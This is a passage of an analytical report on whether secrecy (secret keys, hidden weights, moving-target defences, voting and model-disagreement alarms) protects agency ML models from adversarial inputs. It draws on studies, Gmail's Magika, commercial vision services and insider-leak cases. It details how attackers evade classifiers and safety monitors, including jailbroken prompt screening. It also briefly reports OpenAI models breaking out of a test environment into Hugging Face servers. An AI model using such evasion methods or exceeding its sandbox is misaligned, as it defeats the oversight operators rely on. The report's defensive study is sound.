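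Shuffling a whole picture destroys the shapes in it, which matters more for photographs than for digits. MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya of Tokyo Metropolitan University tried to avoid this in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). They divided each picture into small square blocks and used the same secret pattern to scramble the pixels inside each block. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.45 per cent with blocks two pixels wide and 76.22 per cent with blocks 16 pixels wide. On ImageNet, blocks four pixels wide kept accuracy close to the ordinary model's 72 per cent, and every attack in the main tests succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that the defence withstood attackers who guessed keys or trained surrogate models with their own keys.

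Smaller blocks allow fewer keys. A colour block two pixels wide contains 12 values, which can be shuffled in 12!, or about 479 million, ways. Another version of the defence inverts half of the values instead of shuffling them, which gives only 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 keys for the same block. With blocks four pixels wide, which the paper recommends, the inverting version has about 3 × 10¹³ keys. But the paper accepts that a guess close to the right key may be enough, so even these counts overstate the protection.

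Both defences failed once the attacker could query the complete system. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tried three attacks that need only the target's answers, not its key. The attacks succeeded about 99 per cent of the time or more against both the defence of Taran and colleagues and AprilPyone and Kiya's own block-wise version. The earlier block-wise paper reported only 11.3 per cent success for one of these attacks, against a model with smaller blocks. Both papers list the same settings for that attack, so perhaps the earlier attacker did not receive answers from the complete, keyed system.

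A closed network rules out attacks of this kind. There the key is worth having if deceptive inputs prepared under one key fail under another. AprilPyone and Kiya's remedy for the query attacks provides some indirect evidence. They trained nine models with different keys and let them vote on the label, but showed the attacker the output of only one. The results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the block sizes:

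| Block width, visible model | Block width, other eight | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Success rates of the three attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 95.38 | 58.33, 9.21, 11.32 |
| 16 | 16 | 79.63 | 25.71, 6.18, 16.49 |
| 16 | 2 | 95.56 | 8.90, 1.73, 0.82 |

In the first row, an attacker who saw one model's output beat the vote 58 per cent of the time with its best attack, although the other eight models had different keys. Models with different keys therefore still shared many mistakes. The design in the last row did much better because the visible model was unlike the voters and worked as a decoy. An adversary preparing its own surrogate models would not have to rely on the decoy, because it could read the published method and use two-pixel blocks. The first row is therefore probably a better guide to how much protection a secret key adds on a closed network.

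### Choosing a model at random

A moving-target defence keeps changing the model that an attacker faces. In an early example, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, drew a network at random for each picture. As in the disclosure game, they calculated odds that an attacker could not exploit even if it knew them. For handwritten digits they used three networks of different designs, and the attacker could prepare its inputs on any one of them. The error rates, in per cent, were:

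| Network that classifies the picture | Attack prepared on convolutional | Attack prepared on perceptron | Attack prepared on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 |
| Recurrent | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 |

A defender with only one network would do best with the convolutional one, which would be wrong 88 per cent of the time under the worst attack. Choosing among the three networks at random, with probabilities of 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665, reduces this to about 71 per cent whichever attack the adversary uses. With six networks on ImageNet, the error rate under the worst attack was 78 per cent for the best single network and 58 per cent for the random choice.

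These gains are larger than those from concealment in the disclosure game, but a detector that is wrong 71 per cent of the time under attack is still poor. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the networks. The attack on the convolutional network fooled each of the three networks at least 64 per cent of the time. Their game also excluded inputs prepared against all the networks together. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls the design a weak form of moving target because an attacker who knows the three to six models may be able to find one input that fools them all.

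Choosing among models at random with equal odds can be worse than always using the best one. After Sengupta and colleagues hardened their three digit-recognition networks with adversarial training, the worst attack fooled them 20, 10 and 40 per cent of the time, an average of 23 per cent. The convolutional network alone was never wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Their published figures imply that using the convolutional network 60 per cent of the time and the perceptron otherwise would have cut the worst rate to 16 per cent. But they tried the worst attack on only 20 pictures, so each of these differences amounts to about one picture.

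Averages like these describe a single attempt. Suppose an agency has five models and a forgery fools one of them. If the agency draws a model afresh each time, one submission succeeds with probability 0.2, but ten submissions of the same file succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the agency draws one model and keeps it for a month, the adversary's chance of success stays at 0.2 however often it tries that month. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a random defence the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They demonstrated it on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. As the attacker repeated its attempts, this defence became less accurate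 than a version that used the same noise every time and so gave constant answers.

Lucas and colleagues also fixed the noise in three published defences to test whether randomness had made them robust. Fixing it made almost no difference to two of them. The third, which cleans each picture with an image generator, was right 88 per cent of the time under attack with fresh noise and 67 per cent with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

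The nag factor assumes that attempts are cheap and safe, which Lucas and colleagues state openly. Suppose instead that each attempt works with probability p, the agency notices a failure with probability d, and the adversary must stop once that happens. Its chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 0.2, the chance is 71 per cent if the agency notices one failure in ten, 33 per cent if it notices half, and 20 per cent if it notices them all. An agency that draws models at random therefore needs to record and investigate failed attempts, or the randomness may help the adversary.

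Randomness helps the agency when the adversary must succeed every time. Suppose a satellite photographs a disguised launcher ten times, and the disguise fools four of the agency's five models. If one randomly chosen model examines all ten photographs, the launcher stays hidden with probability 0.8. If the agency picks a model at random for each photograph, the probability falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Random choice therefore works better for finding something hidden than for stopping a single forgery, provided that analysts follow up one detection among nine misses.

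### Replacing models on a schedule

Replacing a model has a separate benefit, because what the adversary has learned about the old one may no longer apply. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, measured this with pools of ten models. They made each model by making small random changes to the weights of a shared base model, then retraining it on pictures altered differently for each model. They also gave some models adversarial training. The most confident suitable model answers each query, and a new pool replaces the old one after 1,000 queries.

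Amich and colleagues collected inputs that had fooled the first pool and tried them on the next four pools. About 87 per cent of the inputs stopped working on handwritten digits, compared with about 21 per cent on CIFAR-10, a harder task. To disable that 21 per cent, the defender had to produce ten new models. However, the adversary would not know which inputs had stopped working and could not find out from a closed network.

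Morphence-2.0 also resisted attacks better than a single model with adversarial training. Under a query attack on CIFAR-10, it was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the single model. But much of its advantage came from a detector that sends unusual inputs to the hardened models. Against one transfer attack on CIFAR-10, the earlier version without this detector was right only 10 per cent of the time, no better than an undefended model. The detector raised this to 28 or 52 per cent, depending on its threshold. The stricter threshold lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about four points.

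A schedule of 1,000 queries would be absurd for a busy agency. One that screened a million files a day would use up 1,000 pools, or 10,000 models, every day. Amich and colleagues give a condition for never running out:

K · Q · T_q > T_n,

where K is the number of pools in reserve, Q is the number of queries each pool answers, T_q is the time per query and T_n is the time needed to build a pool. If a pool takes ten hours to build, a query takes a tenth of a second and one pool is in reserve, each pool must answer more than 360,000 queries. Large models take far longer to train, so an agency could replace them only every few weeks or months.

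Independent tests of moving-target defences have been less favourable. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested Morphence, MTDeep and two other defences, DeepMTD and StratDef, on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. Their attackers first queried each defence to learn how it labelled samples, then trained several kinds of surrogate model. The share of disguised malicious programs that got past the target after fooling the surrogates reached 96 per cent on both Android collections and 42 per cent on the Windows programs, where the attackers could make fewer changes. Attacks that used queries throughout reached evasion rates of 91 to 100 per cent.

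Some of the moving-target defences hardly changed during these tests. MTDeep's calculation always selected a single model, and DeepMTD, which replaces its models only when idle, seems to have had little chance to do so. An input that had got past Morphence, MTDeep or DeepMTD once also got past the same defence in all 100 repeated attempts. StratDef, which mixes several kinds of model, was less predictable. On two of the three collections, inputs that had got past it once did so again in only about 53 and 65 per cent of attempts. Many of the moving-target defences were no better than a single neural network with adversarial training.

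Rashid and Such could also estimate from outside how many queries Morphence would answer before changing its models, which would let an attacker finish before the change. They recommend that defenders not let users' activity decide when models change. A government agency can easily follow this advice by replacing models on secret dates.

Against the less static defences, attackers who had the training data often did no better than attackers who had only the target's answers. Rashid and Such suggest that surrogates trained on those answers reproduced the target's behaviour more closely. Keeping training data private may therefore do very little to protect a model that outsiders can query, which is another reason to keep the model on a closed network.

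### Voting

An agency can also run several models on every input and take the majority's answer. Suppose a forgery fools each of three models with probability 0.35. If the failures are independent, it fools at least two with probability

3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ ≈ 0.28.

If the models always fail together, the vote fails with probability 0.35 and the two extra models achieve nothing. The agency could instead use a veto, treating a file as forged if any model says so. The table compares the rules, assuming that each model also wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files:

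| Rule | Forgeries missed, independent (%) | Forgeries missed, always together (%) | False alarms, independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| Majority of three | 28 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Veto by any of three | 4 | 35 | 14 |

A majority vote of three models can miss more forgeries than any one of them would alone. If each model misses 35 per cent and they all miss the same forgeries, the vote also misses 35 per cent, but if every successful forgery fools exactly two models, the vote misses 52.5 per cent. An adversary who knows about the vote has good reason to aim to fool just two. Voting also raises the failure rate when models fail independently and each is more likely than not to fail. If each fails 65 per cent of the time, the majority fails 72 per cent of the time, and many of the transfer attacks in earlier experiments succeeded that often.

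In the simplified model of gradients, the target's private part has no effect on how much a transfer attack raises the loss, so averaging the outputs of more models of the same kind would not help. Adding models also had a limited effect in AprilPyone and Kiya's vote, where going from three keyed models to nine raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 83.7 to 87.0 per cent.

Voting works better when the models make different mistakes, and developers can train for this. When Amich and colleagues retrained each model on differently altered pictures, the share of successful inputs that also fooled another model fell from 95 to 86 per cent for one attack on CIFAR-10 and from 84 to 78 per cent for another. Adversarially training only some of the models reduced this share further. Sengupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks trained on separate parts of a dataset still have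 largely the same weaknesses. Rashid and Such recommend combining different kinds of model, such as neural networks and random forests, because the defences that did so generally held up better. These methods reduce shared mistakes but do not make failures independent, so an agency should measure how often its models fail together before it relies on a calculation like the one above.

In Rashid and Such's tests, a veto was among the hardest defences to evade. None of the transfer attacks on Windows programs got past it when the attackers lacked the training data. But Rashid and Such consider it unsuitable for malware detection because it had a much higher false-alarm rate than most of the other defences.

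### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between models can alert an analyst even if nobody knows which model is right, but this fails if the models are too similar. DeepMTD treats an input as suspicious when too few of its models agree, but it makes those models by altering a single base network. Attackers evaded it easily in Rashid and Such's tests.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, attacked a classifier that screens chatbot prompts for harmful requests, then compared its scores with those of a second classifier that the attack had not targeted. Of 49 harmful inputs that the first classifier scored as safe after the attack, Meta's Llama Guard classifier flagged 37, or 75.5 per cent. The best second classifier flagged 93.9 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, flagged 83.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.7 per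 cent of 1,000 harmless prompts.

Leong found no strong evidence that a second classifier is more useful if its architecture is different. Architecture explained about 1.1 per cent of the variance in disagreement, but the comparison included only four classifiers, and Leong warns that it cannot rule out an effect. An agency choosing a second model should therefore test candidates on successful attacks rather than rely on design differences listed on a data sheet.

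Disagreement between models is a weaker alarm against an adversary who prepares for it. With full access to two related classifiers, an attacker got both to score the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. In another test, having to avoid disagreement blocked the attack on 70 per cent of prompts with one pair of models but only 30 per cent with another. These figures suggest that the agency could use secrecy inexpensively by sorting with a well-known commercial model and hiding the identity of the second model, so that an adversary would not know which disagreement to avoid. The second model can be less accurate than the first, as long as it fails on different inputs and rarely raises false alarms.

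Whether the arrangement is practical may still depend on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose an agency screens a million files a day, ten of them deceptive, and its alarm performs as GPT-4o-mini did. It would catch about eight of the ten and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 840 would be real. Checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 70 analysts a full working day. The false alarm rate could also be higher in service than in the laboratory. Another of Leong's alarms, which detects changes in the overall pattern of scores, produced 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

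The agency has far fewer false alarms to handle when the adversary wants its material to be seen. A forged video has to be among the thousand or so files that reach an analyst, and comparing models on those files alone would produce about seven false alarms a day. An adversary hiding a launcher wants any picture of it to stay among the other 999,000 files, where the agency must either accept thousands of false alarms or check only a sample.

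## Evidence from deployed systems and real attacks

Most of the models in the laboratory tests were never deployed. A deployed model runs alongside other checks, its owner has to keep it fast and accurate, and attackers target it only if nothing easier works. The best evidence about secrecy in such a system comes from Gmail, where a team from Google and Google DeepMind measured how much protection several kinds of secrecy would add to a single classifier.

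### The file-type classifier in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments for malicious software in stages. After a quick search for known malicious files, a classifier called Magika identifies each attachment's file type. Gmail then sends the attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type, because the specialised scanners are too slow to run on everything. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the scanner most likely to find malicious code in it never examines it. An agency that uses a fast model to decide which images go to which analysts depends on its model in much the same way.

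Google had published Magika, including its weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) guessed that Gmail ran the published version and confirmed it by sending a few files through Gmail, so they had white-box access to a working system without stealing anything. They tested attacks on 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised, and counted an attack as successful if Magika assigned the altered file to the wrong type.

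Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time when the altered file didn't have to work afterwards. When the researchers required files in seven common formats to remain valid, changing 13 bytes achieved the same rate. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so 13 bytes is just under 1 per cent of its input.

With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF delivered to one of their own accounts. To do this, they had to fool Magika and get past Gmail's other rules for attachments. The changes needed to get past those rules could make some recipients less likely to open the file, so an attacker should expect a lower success rate against Gmail as a whole than against Magika alone.

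### What retraining and hidden settings added

Gmail could keep Magika's published design but stop using the published weights. To test this and other changes, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the design and training method and can collect similar files and train surrogate models. They trained their own surrogates on a collection of 20 million files.

The simplest change is to retrain the model from a new random starting point. An attack prepared on one surrogate then succeeded 35 per cent of the time with ten bytes changed, compared with 90 per cent for a white-box attacker, who had the weights. But success rose almost to the white-box level as the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This is consistent with the gradient account of transfer, in which using more surrogates cancels out the peculiarities of each one.

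A different architecture gave more protection against an attacker with a single surrogate. Nasr and colleagues varied the number and size of the network's layers and kept only designs that were at least 95 per cent accurate. An attacker who trained a varied set of these designs did better than one with a single surrogate, though the researchers say even this can't guarantee success against a defender with substantial computing power. All the designs were variations on Magika, so the test provides little evidence about a completely different kind of model.

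Google could also hide which bytes the model reads. Magika takes 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file, and a private version could shift these slices or change their lengths. A single surrogate with the wrong slices did much worse than one with the right ones. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen slices, the success rate passed 90 per cent again. An attacker who could also send test files to the target and see how they were classified could narrow down the likely slices and train fewer surrogates. A closed network would prevent such testing, but the attacker could still train the full set of surrogates.

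These three secrets made the attacker train more models, and how much that costs depends on the size of the model. Many attackers could afford to train thousands of copies of a small network that takes 1,536 bytes as input, but doing the same with a large imagery model would be a serious expense even for a state. Nobody has measured how many copies an attack on such a model would need.

Nasr and colleagues also tried publishing a misleading model. They fine-tuned the public version to minimise

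classification loss + λ · similarity of its gradients to the private model's,

where λ sets how much weight the second term carries. This aims directly at the cosine between surrogate and target. It hardly affected the public model's accuracy, and it made attacks prepared on that model alone less effective. Attackers who used the same method to train further surrogates recovered much of the loss. A misleading release may still waste the time of an adversary who doesn't suspect one.

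Adversarial training, which doesn't depend on secrecy, made the model less accurate on unaltered files. Training against changes of up to ten bytes cut accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15 bytes cut it to below 90 per cent. Attacks succeeded nearly every time when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. Hiding the weights or the slices barely changed accuracy, which matters in a system that handles billions of emails a day.

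### The secret key

The defence that worked best used a secret key to scramble the classifier's input. The system divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES to each block. AES is a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten rounds. The classifier learns from files scrambled with the same key. More rounds would hide more from an attacker, but they made the classifier much less accurate because it could no longer find the patterns that distinguish file types. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

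The attacker in this test knew the method and trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

This is better evidence for a key than most earlier tests on small images, because the attacker adapted to the defence and the defence had to be fast and accurate enough for production. However, the attacker used 512 surrogates against the key but up to 4,096 against the hidden slices, so the two results are not directly comparable. The defence's inventors also ran the test themselves. Some of the 20 per cent may not be due to transfer, because changing enough bytes at random also makes the classifier fail.

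Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtains the key and the weights can still succeed, and that one who can query the target directly does better than one who relies on transferring attacks from another model. They claim only that the key takes away the advantage of having the public model, and accept that attacks prepared on unrelated models might still work. They also concede that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort. People don't judge whether a file is malicious by looking at its bytes, so an attacker who can change 13 of them can often change 1,000.

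The defence may not carry over to harder tasks. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types differ enough for the differences to survive scrambling. They also suspect that it could make a model much less useful where the patterns are subtler, as they probably are in satellite imagery. The earlier keyed defences for photographs lost a lot of accuracy when they scrambled larger blocks.

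The Gmail study also doesn't test the secret that matters most to an agency considering a custom model, which is training data that an outsider can't approximate. The attacker's files closely resembled the ones Google had used, so the results show only the value of keeping weights, settings and keys private.

### Commercial vision services

Large cloud companies sell image-labelling services but keep their architecture and training data private, so these services are the nearest public equivalent to a custom model. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the services run by Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They trained surrogate models on about 5,000 photographs of ten kinds of object and combined these models with nine published attacks in 180 ways. They used each combination to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures.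 An attack succeeded if the service no longer gave the correct label with reasonable confidence.

| Service | Average over the combinations (%) | One-step attack on a well-chosen surrogate, predicted (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 45 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 42 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 29 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 30 | 25.4 |

Mao and colleagues describe the averages in the first column as what an inexperienced attacker would achieve by choosing a combination at random, so these figures suggest that hidden models are fairly safe only against such an attacker. The second column sums their regression coefficients for the most effective attack and the best surrogate in one family of networks. Choosing this pair roughly doubled the success rate against Google and Baidu and more than quadrupled it against AWS and Aliyun.

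The last column weakens the case for secrecy further. The researchers added random noise without using gradients, trying up to 1,000 patterns for each picture until one fooled a surrogate. The noise did better than many of the computed attacks held to the same limit. It shifted every colour value by a tenth of the full range, which a person would probably notice, but that may not matter to an adversary who only wants to keep a model from reading the picture.

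Choosing a good surrogate is harder than the table suggests. No architecture was consistently best, and a network of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. Surrogates pretrained on a large public dataset were slightly worse at causing errors of any kind but slightly better at causing a specific error. Mao and colleagues conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error on the specific task. An attacker can do this against a cloud service that answers every query, but not against a closed network, where its results might be closer to those in the first column.

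The four companies kept much the same things secret, yet the average attack fooled Google's service more than three times as often as Amazon's. Mao and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they matched each company's labels to their own by hand. But which service was attacked explained about 65 per cent of the variation in success rates, far more than any property of the surrogate. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain a low success rate against one of these services, and the services' accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't predict success rates either.

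Newer attacks have done much better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 86 per cent against Baidu and 80 per cent against Aliyun, using one surrogate. It tested only 50 pictures, so the true rate for Baidu could plausibly be between 74 and 93 per cent. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei averaged 60.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 22.9 per cent under an attack from 2023. The paper's own attack reduced accuracy further.

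A few queries to the target can improve a transfer attack. *DP-TRAE* (2025) describes an attack that starts with a surrogate model and then refines the image using the target's responses. It succeeded on 92 per cent of 50 images sent to Baidu's service, and many of them fooled the service before the refinement finished.

General-purpose models from the leading laboratories have not been more resistant. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports attack success rates of 96 per cent against GPT-4o and 94 per cent against GPT-5, again on 50 pictures. Compressing the pictures first, a common defence, still left the rates at 90 per cent or above. An attack counted as a success if the model's description was similar enough to the one the attacker wanted. On the strictest measure, which requires several matching keywords, the rates fell to 8 per cent for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for GPT-5.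 An adversary could therefore expect to mislead such a model about a picture's general content much more often than about its details.

Private training data on a commercial scale has not protected these services, but they recognise everyday objects, and anyone can download photographs of those. An agency's model for radar images might have much less in common with public surrogates, but no published test covers a deployed system of that kind.

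### What real attackers do

Researchers have studied deceptive inputs for more than a decade, yet Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which a real attacker harmed a working system with an input computed from a model's gradients. This is usually explained by attackers nearly always having an easier way. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as an exception, because hiding malicious code from a specialised scanner takes more work than misleading the classifier in front of it.

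Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for computed attacks in the records of a commercial phishing detector in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure of them. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that somebody might have altered to deceive the detector.

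The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25, blurred its logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that attackers had used gradient calculations to make any of the pages, but couldn't rule it out, because a finished page doesn't show how its maker designed it.

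The search would also have missed the most effective attacks, because it covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and those attacks would have made the detector classify a page as genuine with high confidence. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it can't show that computed attacks are rare.

Incident records have a similar weakness. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" found two, and one for "adversarial machine learning" found six. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) examined eight security cases from the database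 and classed six as traditional attacks and two as adversarial.

Most such databases depend on press reports rather than victims' accounts, as *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) points out, and few cover security. If a foreign service deceived an intelligence agency's model, the agency might not find out, and would be unlikely to tell a journalist if it did. The near-absence of such cases from public records is therefore almost no evidence of how often they happen.

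Professional testers can report which attacks work without waiting for a victim to notice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's tests of its own and other products, concludes that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, including against many vision models. The model is usually one part of a larger system, and the testers got their best results by combining weaknesses in several parts.

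Simple tricks limit what secrecy can achieve because they need no surrogate. Suppose an attack succeeds at rate s when the adversary has the model and at rate t when the model is secret, while a simple trick succeeds at rate r in either case. An adversary who uses whichever is better loses

max(s, r) − max(t, r)

when the agency hides the model. If s is 90 per cent and t is 20, hiding the model seems to be worth 70 points. If cropping a picture works 40 per cent of the time, it is worth only 50 points, and if cropping works 90 per cent of the time it is worth nothing. An agency should therefore find out how its model copes with crude edits before it pays to keep the model secret.

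Attackers rarely compute gradients, but that doesn't show secrecy is useless, because they may rely on simple tricks partly because companies hide their models. Apruzzese and colleagues note that outsiders often can't observe a production model or even reach it. When the weights were public, as in Gmail, an attack needed to change only a few bytes. If more models were as easy to obtain, more attackers might compute their inputs.

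Intelligence services also have different costs from criminals. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that a criminal business using deceptive inputs spends more on building tools that can produce many varied attacks with no recognisable signature than on the computation. A service planning one deception may need only one input, so it avoids most of that expense and can spend months on the computation.

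A public contest in evading phishing detectors shows that the usual measures capture an attacker's effort poorly. The contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, and four teams fully succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but its two members took up to 42 days and relied on their expertise in web pages. The single contestant who used 608 queries finished within 12 days. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its work, yet a limit on queries would have stopped it before the others.

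Secrecy about the rest of the system may be more useful than secrecy about the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks, which cover automated behaviour, account access, activity patterns and finally content. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may respond differently to identical posts, so the spammer doesn't know what to change. An agency could get some of the same benefit by checking a file's origin and history as well as its contents, since an adversary can't practise evading checks it doesn't know about.

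### How secrets get out

An agency's secret is only worth something until the adversary learns it. As Kerckhoffs warned about codebooks, the risk grows with the number of people who hold the secret and the time they hold it. If n people know it and each has an independent chance p of revealing it in a year, the chance that it is still safe after T years is

(1 − p)ⁿᵀ.

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret known to five people has a 99 per cent chance of lasting one year. With 50 people over five years, the chance falls to about 61 per cent. The 0.2 per cent is only an illustration, but a custom model usually involves many people, including the contractor's engineers, the staff who label the data and the administrators of every site where the model runs.

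Insiders have taken valuable AI secrets from companies with large security budgets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The documents described infrastructure for training models, not model weights.

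Ding began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) stresses that Ding used his ordinary credentials and approved tools, which defences against outside intruders are not designed to catch. An agency in the same position could have trusted a compromised model for nearly two years. Replacing the model regularly would shorten that period only if the person who leaked the first version couldn't also access its replacement.

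Secrets can leak through conversations as well as files. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives used, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge remains an allegation. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed why AI companies need tighter control over what their employees can access.

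An adversary may not need a model's weights if it can get a document or overhear a meeting that describes the design. The hidden slices in the Gmail test forced the attacker to train thousands of surrogates, but a design note could specify them in a few numbers. With those numbers, the attacker could more easily attack the model as a retrained copy of a known design. The name of the public base model behind an adapted model is just as short and probably more useful to an attacker.

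Outside suppliers give an adversary more places to look for an agency's model or training data. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers. If a contractor keeps an agency's model or data on a shared platform, the agency depends on that platform's security as well as the contractor's.

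An adversary who captures a drone, vehicle or handheld device can also get the model stored on it. Many chips have a secure area that even the device's owner can't inspect, but it is too small and slow to run a large model. Developers therefore disguise the weights, do the heavy calculations on the ordinary part of the chip and correct the results in the secure area. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested several published schemes of this type and made close working copies of the protected models. They also proposed a stronger scheme, under which the copies were only about as accurate as those an attacker could make without seeing the disguised weights. They tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it would resist a new one.

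The attack works because the protected models were fine-tuned from public ones. Fine-tuning left much of the public model's structure in place, so the attacker could compare the disguised weights with the public weights and work out most of the difference. A custom model trained from scratch would leave the attacker no public model to compare it with, an advantage that laboratory tests of transfer don't measure.

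The advantage is limited, because whoever holds the device can also run the model on it. The adversary can try as many inputs as it likes without anyone noticing, and may not need a surrogate or the weights. An agency that expects to lose devices should put a different model on them from the one its analysts use at headquarters. It would also have to replace any secret key on the device, which usually means retraining the model.

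An adversary that can query a model can also build a copy from its answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers need fewer queries when they use each round of answers to choose more informative questions. The survey cites work that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources, as well as attacks on models for driving and finance. Service providers can watch for suspicious queries, limit access or make the answers less precise, but each of these defenses can make the service worse for honest users.

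Rashid and Such's tests of malware detectors showed that such a copy can be good enough for rehearsing attacks. A closed network prevents this kind of copying only if outsiders can't query a closely related model elsewhere. A vendor's free public detector or a government website that accepts or rejects passport photographs could give them that access. If an agency needs one model for the public and another for its analysts, it should train the two separately and check that attacks on the first don't also work on the second.

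## What custom government models cost and when they repay it

Governments often want their own models to keep data private, avoid depending on one supplier, or use material that no commercial model has learned from. They rarely cite resistance to deception as a reason. Any protection against deception is an added benefit for an agency that already needs a custom model for one of the more common reasons, but an agency that wants only that protection must weigh it against the expense, the delay and the ordinary mistakes of a model that may be weaker.

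### Commercial assistants in government versions

The Pentagon's most widely used AI service runs on commercial models. GenAI.mil, a website where military staff can use chatbots, opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the site by that date.

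Officials said that adding Grok would help in "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Privacy is another reason for having government versions, which keep what staff type away from the systems that serve consumers, as TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* explains. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records from a lawsuit to show that the Pentagon had also asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

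None of these aims requires a model that reads documents differently from the public version. The Pentagon advertised ChatGPT Mil as a familiar commercial experience in a secure setting. An adversary planting a misleading report could therefore test it first on the consumer versions of all three products, although it wouldn't know how closely they match the government versions.

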